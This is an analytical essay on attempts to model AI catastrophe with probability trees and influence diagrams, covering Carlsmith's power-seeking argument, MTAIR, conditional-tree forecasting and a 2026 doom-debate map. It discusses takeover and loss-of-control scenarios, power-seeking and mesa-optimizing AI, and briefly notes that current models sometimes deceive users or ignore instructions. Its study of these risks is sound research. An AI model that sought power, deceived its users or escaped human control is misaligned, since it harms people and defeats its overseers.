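Some disagreements about the numbers are about what words mean. In 2026 a participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, described a group attempt to draw the arguments about AI doom as trees. The trees sprawled because the group had not agreed on what counts as a goal, or whether an indifferent AI counts as misaligned. The participant called probabilities for such claims "just intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure" and proposed instead to calculate the chance of doom by multiplying three probabilities: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI can change them, and that they worsen faster than people can correct them.

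This is clearer about what would count as evidence, because people can at least try to measure how fast something is getting worse. But "dangerous conditions" still needs a definition. The formula also multiplies three unconditional probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent. If an AI is able to make conditions worse, they are surely more likely to worsen too fast to correct.

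Muehlhauser's definitions also leave it unclear where some AIs belong. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky argued that advanced AI need not be either Friendly or Unfriendly. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one without pursuing any overall aim in the world. Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful "tool" AI could work the same way, would be far safer than an AI that acts on its own, and might even help people solve the problem of friendliness. By the tree's definitions, a superhuman tool would count as uFAI because it lacks good goals, but a reader could just as well put it under Other.

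The choice of category matters more than most of the numbers. In the worked example, uFAI has a utility of 0 and the total chance of a good outcome is 0.029. If tools accounted for half of uFAI's 0.52 probability and led to a good outcome half the time, the total would rise by 0.13, compared with the 0.014 added by the $30 billion push.

Karnofsky's picture proved only partly right. People do use AI models to answer questions, but developers have also turned them into agents, and Todd counts "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model carry out tasks, among the four drivers of recent progress. The same model can be a tool for one user and an agent for another. Today's models also aren't clearly friendly or unfriendly, since they are useful to many people but sometimes deceive their users or ignore instructions. Someone who expects a later AI to escape human control can reply that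 Muehlhauser meant his labels for that system, and nothing about current models refutes this.

The idea of a first event has also become harder to apply. AI has overtaken people at different tasks in different years, so there was no single day on which superhuman AI arrived. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are, by Alexander's estimate, only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. A strict threshold, such as the first AI that is far better than people in every relevant way, would restore a single event and keep the five branches mutually exclusive. Nobody has built such an AI yet. But the order matters most if the first such AI becomes too powerful to stop, as the institute expected. If several companies cross the threshold within months of each other, the outcome may depend more on how their systems interact than on which was first.

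The evidence has changed most clearly on brain emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI has advanced faster than almost everyone expected. AI may speed up work on emulation, but an emulation that depends on very powerful AI would probably come after that AI, and so belong downstream of another branch. The illustrative 0.07 for emulation coming first now looks too high. At 0.01, with q still 0.2, emulation would contribute 0.002 to the chance of a good outcome instead of 0.014. The private push formally has until 2042, but it would have to succeed before superhuman AI arrives.

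Morphological analysis, which Muehlhauser had set aside as the more detailed option, doesn't need a first event. Convergence Analysis describes how Kilian and colleagues applied it to AI with 14 factors, among them the speed of the transition, the leading actors and the state of safety research. The possible values gave more than 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed experts and used software to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the experts' answers. This avoids forcing every future into one of five categories, but the scenarios depend on the accuracy of the expert forecasts. Herrington's 2026 map keeps the tree and divides futures by the kind of world that results, such as one with a single dominant AI.

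## What happened when others built and filled such trees

When Muehlhauser drew his tree, the Singularity Institute already had a model called The Uncertain Future, a web application for thinking about when human-level AI might arrive. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. Users drew probability distributions for separate questions, such as how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and whether a nuclear war would interfere. Expert opinions appeared beside the entry boxes so that users could borrow figures on subjects they knew little about. The software combined the answers in a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram without the decisions and utilities. Many users found that their answers gave the future they considered most likely a probability of less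 than half.

Rayhawk and colleagues called The Uncertain Future "an early trial project" and hoped to add more variables. By June 2012 it was getting little attention. One LessWrong reader, who thought the institute had put a fair amount of work into it, asked whether the institute's website even linked to it. That month, Anna Salamon and others were working on another model, written in the numerical computing program MATLAB, which they do not seem to have published. The Uncertain Future had a structure and a way to collect estimates, but it dealt with when AI would arrive, and a donor also needs to know what would make the arrival go well.

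Several later projects went further. Their resemblance to Muehlhauser's tree doesn't show that he inspired them, but they do test the same method.

### One path to catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of a single path in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimated the probability of each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The last column below follows from his figures.

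| Premise | Probability | Chance that the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.350 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.130 |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 0.40 | 0.312 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.073 |
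| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.003 |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Drawn as a tree, this has seven endings, and Carlsmith is interested in only one. The other six, which share 95% of the probability, include flourishing futures, extinction by pandemic and AI disasters that take some other route. Muehlhauser's five-way split had to cover all of these. Carlsmith could ignore them and spend his effort on the arguments for each number, which is why his report contains far more evidence than the 2012 tree. He carried out the estimation that Muehlhauser had wanted, but for only one path. A donor couldn't use the report to choose a project, and Carlsmith says he isn't asking which interventions would reduce the risk.

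In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total. If he changed only one number, it must have been the third or the fifth, which would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.78, because setting any of the other four to 1 would leave the total below 8%. He may instead have changed several by smaller amounts.

Open Philanthropy also asked other AI safety researchers for their own figures on the six premises. The median of their totals was about 9%, but the totals varied enormously, and a few researchers were reluctant to accept the breakdown. A later workshop found one reason why the premises are hard to estimate. Even if the third premise is true, some developers may have built well-behaved AIs that help with defence. Anyone estimating the fourth premise therefore has to average in their head over very different worlds, which a tree would put on separate branches.

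### A diagram of the whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) aimed for breadth instead. David Manheim (2021) introduced a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. This version extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of disagreements. The team built it in Analytica, the program Muehlhauser had pointed to in 2012.

The diagram begins with analogies such as human evolution, and with progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI. These feed into the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and then into how abruptly its abilities would grow. Another part covers whether training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a system that pursues goals its developers did not choose. Safety research programmes affect the answers to several of these questions. The diagram ends with the ways things could go wrong, including a takeover by one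 AI or coalition and a more gradual loss of human control.

This is much of the structure Muehlhauser had in mind, but the team mostly left out the numbers. In 2021 it described the quantitative half as largely at the planning stage. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the sequence, treats collecting expert estimates as related but distinct work and asks readers how to proceed. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes "initial" software that can take probability estimates.

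Numbers alone would not have been enough to choose an action either. An arrow in the diagram means that information about one variable changes the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. That is enough for a forecast, but a donor deciding whether to pay for something needs to know what effect the payment would have. The same problem arose with the private push, where observing a push was different from causing one.

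Members of the project later built a smaller model that does include numbers. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the model uses Carlsmith's argument as its "inside view", an estimate based on a detailed account of how the event would happen. Users set the six probabilities with sliders or load the reviewers' figures. They can also give weight to "outside views", which are based on comparisons with things such as the track record of past futurists.

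The builders wanted to represent the reviewers' disagreement, so they replaced each of the six numbers with a range of possible values. As they widened the ranges around Carlsmith's original figures, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The drop comes from using the median and doesn't show that AI is safer the less anyone knows about it. For example, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09, but their mean is 0.25, the same as if each step had a single estimate of 0.5. The mean is the number to use for a decision based on expected value. If survival needed the two steps instead, the same uncertainty would make the median chance of catastrophe 0.91.

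The mean stays the same only if the estimates are independent. Someone pessimistic about one of Carlsmith's premises is probably pessimistic about others. In the small case, if both steps always had the same probability, the mean would be 0.41 instead of 0.25. The builders acknowledge that such correlations probably exist but leave them out of their model.

### Finding the questions that matter most

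Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took on the narrower task of looking for future events that would change people's minds about AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The trees start from the present, branch on whether certain warning signs appear, and end with the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

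They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked them to name an event that was at least 10% likely and would substantially change this figure, and to give the new figure if it happened. By default, the interview continued to a second and a third event, each a stronger sign of danger than the last. The interviewers had planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years worked badly for people who expected fast progress, so they began to let participants choose their own. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

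Most of the events were too vague to forecast, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with definite conditions. One concerns an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves as true if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds for frozen assets, travel, internet access, housing or jobs.

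To score a question, the researchers used each person's probability for the event, c, and for extinction, U, with and without that event. Their value of information (VOI) is the expected change in the person's belief:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability has moved. For a new probability p and an old one r,

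D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

They then divided the result by the person's highest possible VOI, which is the VOI of a question whose answer would settle the matter. A score of 5% means that the answer would remove, on average, 5% of the person's uncertainty about extinction.

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the administrative warning shot at 0.5%, but would raise the probability of extinction to 10% if the warning shot occurred. The formula gives a value of information (VOI) of about 0.0020. The maximum VOI for someone who starts at 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question's VOI is about 25% of the maximum.

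Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters gave snap judgements of about a minute per question, and five people who knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts. The main survey had 13 questions, including two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions, so each question got only four to six expert answers. A later survey of seven superforecasters added two more interview questions and eight more from forecasting sites.

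The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. They also found different questions informative:

| Event | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
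| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high but safety indicators are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned (reliably does what people intend), by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The last of these was the most informative to the experts. The superforecasters would on average become slightly *less* worried if it happened, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built highly capable AI. Two people can therefore agree that an event has occurred, yet one becomes more worried and the other less.

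Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as the popular ones from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this could be chance (p = 0.10). The result is encouraging, though people on those sites had not been trying to write questions about extinction. One of the popular questions was about brain emulation, the technology in Muehlhauser's private push. It scored 0.23%, so these superforecasters would learn little about extinction from it. However, the survey didn't ask about good outcomes, which the push was meant to achieve.

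The ranking of individual questions is much weaker evidence. One person scored the administrative warning shot at 25%, which accounts for most of its 3.55% average. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The first round of filtering also worked badly for experts. A question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

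McCaslin and colleagues built one complete tree. They took the superforecasters' four top questions, which have 16 possible combinations of answers, and asked for the probability of each combination and of extinction given that combination. They gave this task only to superforecasters because it was so laborious, and seven responded. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. But the starting level had risen to 0.94% since the main survey because two of the seven had changed their minds, one from 1% to 4.2%. Recent events or the effort of thinking through the scenarios may have caused this.

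The forecasters also struggled with conditional probabilities. Their first answers often broke the rules of probability. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, a warning sign a 20% chance, and extinction after that sign a 10% chance. The last two figures imply a 2% chance of both, which is more than the 1% given for extinction overall. The survey checked for this and prompted people to revise. It could not check whether the revised answers were any good, and nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over many decades. The questions for 2030 will give the first chance to see whether people change their minds as they said they would.

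This project contributed more to sensitivity analysis than to any other part of the 2012 proposal, because it measured which uncertainties matter to a forecast. It helped less with choosing actions. The institute's scores measure changes in belief, whether or not these would change which project a donor funds, and the links in its trees need not be causal. For example, a million deaths would be highly informative, but knowing this wouldn't help a donor choose which safety project to support.

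### A tree for anyone's numbers

Sean Herrington's 2026 map of the doom debate came out of a group project at AI Safety Camp, and it leaves all the estimates to the user. The user chooses a danger, such as existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree then splits the future four times. The first split is whether AI makes the danger worse. If it does, the second is whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. If it comes from one, the user estimates how likely it is that the AI has an internal model of the catastrophe and, if so, that it expects its own actions to cause one.

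The user enters how likely each kind of world is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it, and the website calculates the total chance of catastrophe. Its sensitivity analysis is the derivative of this total with respect to each input. The derivative with respect to the chance of catastrophe in one kind of world is that world's probability. In an example from the group, one person raises the chance of catastrophe in worlds with several AIs from 10% to 15%, and their total rises by 2.2 percentage points, so they must give such worlds a probability of about 0.44. The derivative with respect to a split between two kinds of world depends on how much more dangerous one is than the other. If they are equally dangerous, the split doesn't affect the total, even if people disagree strongly about it.

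The website can also compare two people and show which disagreements contribute most to the gap between their totals. Resolving a disagreement may widen that gap. For example, if a pessimist is unusually hopeful about one branch and an optimist talks them out of it, the pessimist's total rises further. The site includes preset worldviews of well-known people, but AI produced these from public statements and the people have not endorsed them.

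The group reported that before drawing the tree, they had assumed a dangerous AI would intend the harm. Filling in the opposite branch led them to consider powerful, otherwise aligned AIs that make catastrophic mistakes, which they decided was significantly more likely than they had thought. This is good evidence for Muehlhauser's insistence on covering every possibility, since a chain like Carlsmith's doesn't require anyone to examine the branches it leaves out.

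Commenters liked the exercise but objected to the questions. One thought that the last two splits, about what the AI knows and expects, had no bearing on the forecast. Others wanted questions about the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, whether current safety techniques would keep working and whether governments would agree to a ban. Herrington's group had looked for a structure that people with any worldview could accept. The complaints suggest that the questions people most want to argue about are hard to fit into such a structure. The first split was also difficult, because whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely depends on a comparison with a world that has no such AI, and the group had debated at length how to define that world.

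The map implements sensitivity analysis more fully than the other projects, and readers can use it within minutes. Its structure is deliberately small, users supply their own estimates, and it has no nodes for actions.

### From a tree to a decision

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe what else a government would need before it could rely on a tree. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. They define risk modelling as both building scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. By this standard, MTAIR had detailed scenarios but few estimates. Muehlhauser's starter tree gave five estimates but included almost no scenarios.

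They criticise much current work on AI for measuring only what a model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is one input to a risk model, but calculating expected damage also requires estimates of who would use the AI, against which targets and against what defences. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a risk model for cyberattacks that combines how often attacks begin, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Experts estimate how much AI changes each factor. Cyberattacks happen often enough to provide some data, which is a large advantage over a tree about the first superhuman AI.

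Splitting a risk into so many steps raises the old worry about long chains of estimates. Jakub Krys, drawing on workshops with experts, prefers detailed models to one broad question about annual risk, but he treats whether the detailed estimates can be combined reliably as a separate problem. Touzet and colleagues want modellers to represent the dependencies between steps explicitly, report their uncertainty and revise the model after new tests and incidents.

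Their main addition is a proposal for how to use the estimates. Developers would model the risks of a new system, independent experts would audit the model, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit fixed in advance before certifying the system for use. Muehlhauser instead wanted to find the action with the highest expected value, which requires a utility for every ending. A regulator with a limit needs only the probability and size of the harms, and can refuse a system without knowing the best alternative.

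Touzet and colleagues also looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all of these fields combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees. Such a guarantee shows that a particular failure cannot happen under stated conditions, not just that it is rare. Engineers can often provide one because they designed the parts, but AI developers train their systems on data and have no complete blueprint of how the systems work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems that people can prove are safe. Adding branches to a probability tree would not provide such a proof. They leave policymakers to set the limits on risk, since how much risk to accept is a value judgement. The utilities that Muehlhauser never gave to four of his five branches are also value judgements.
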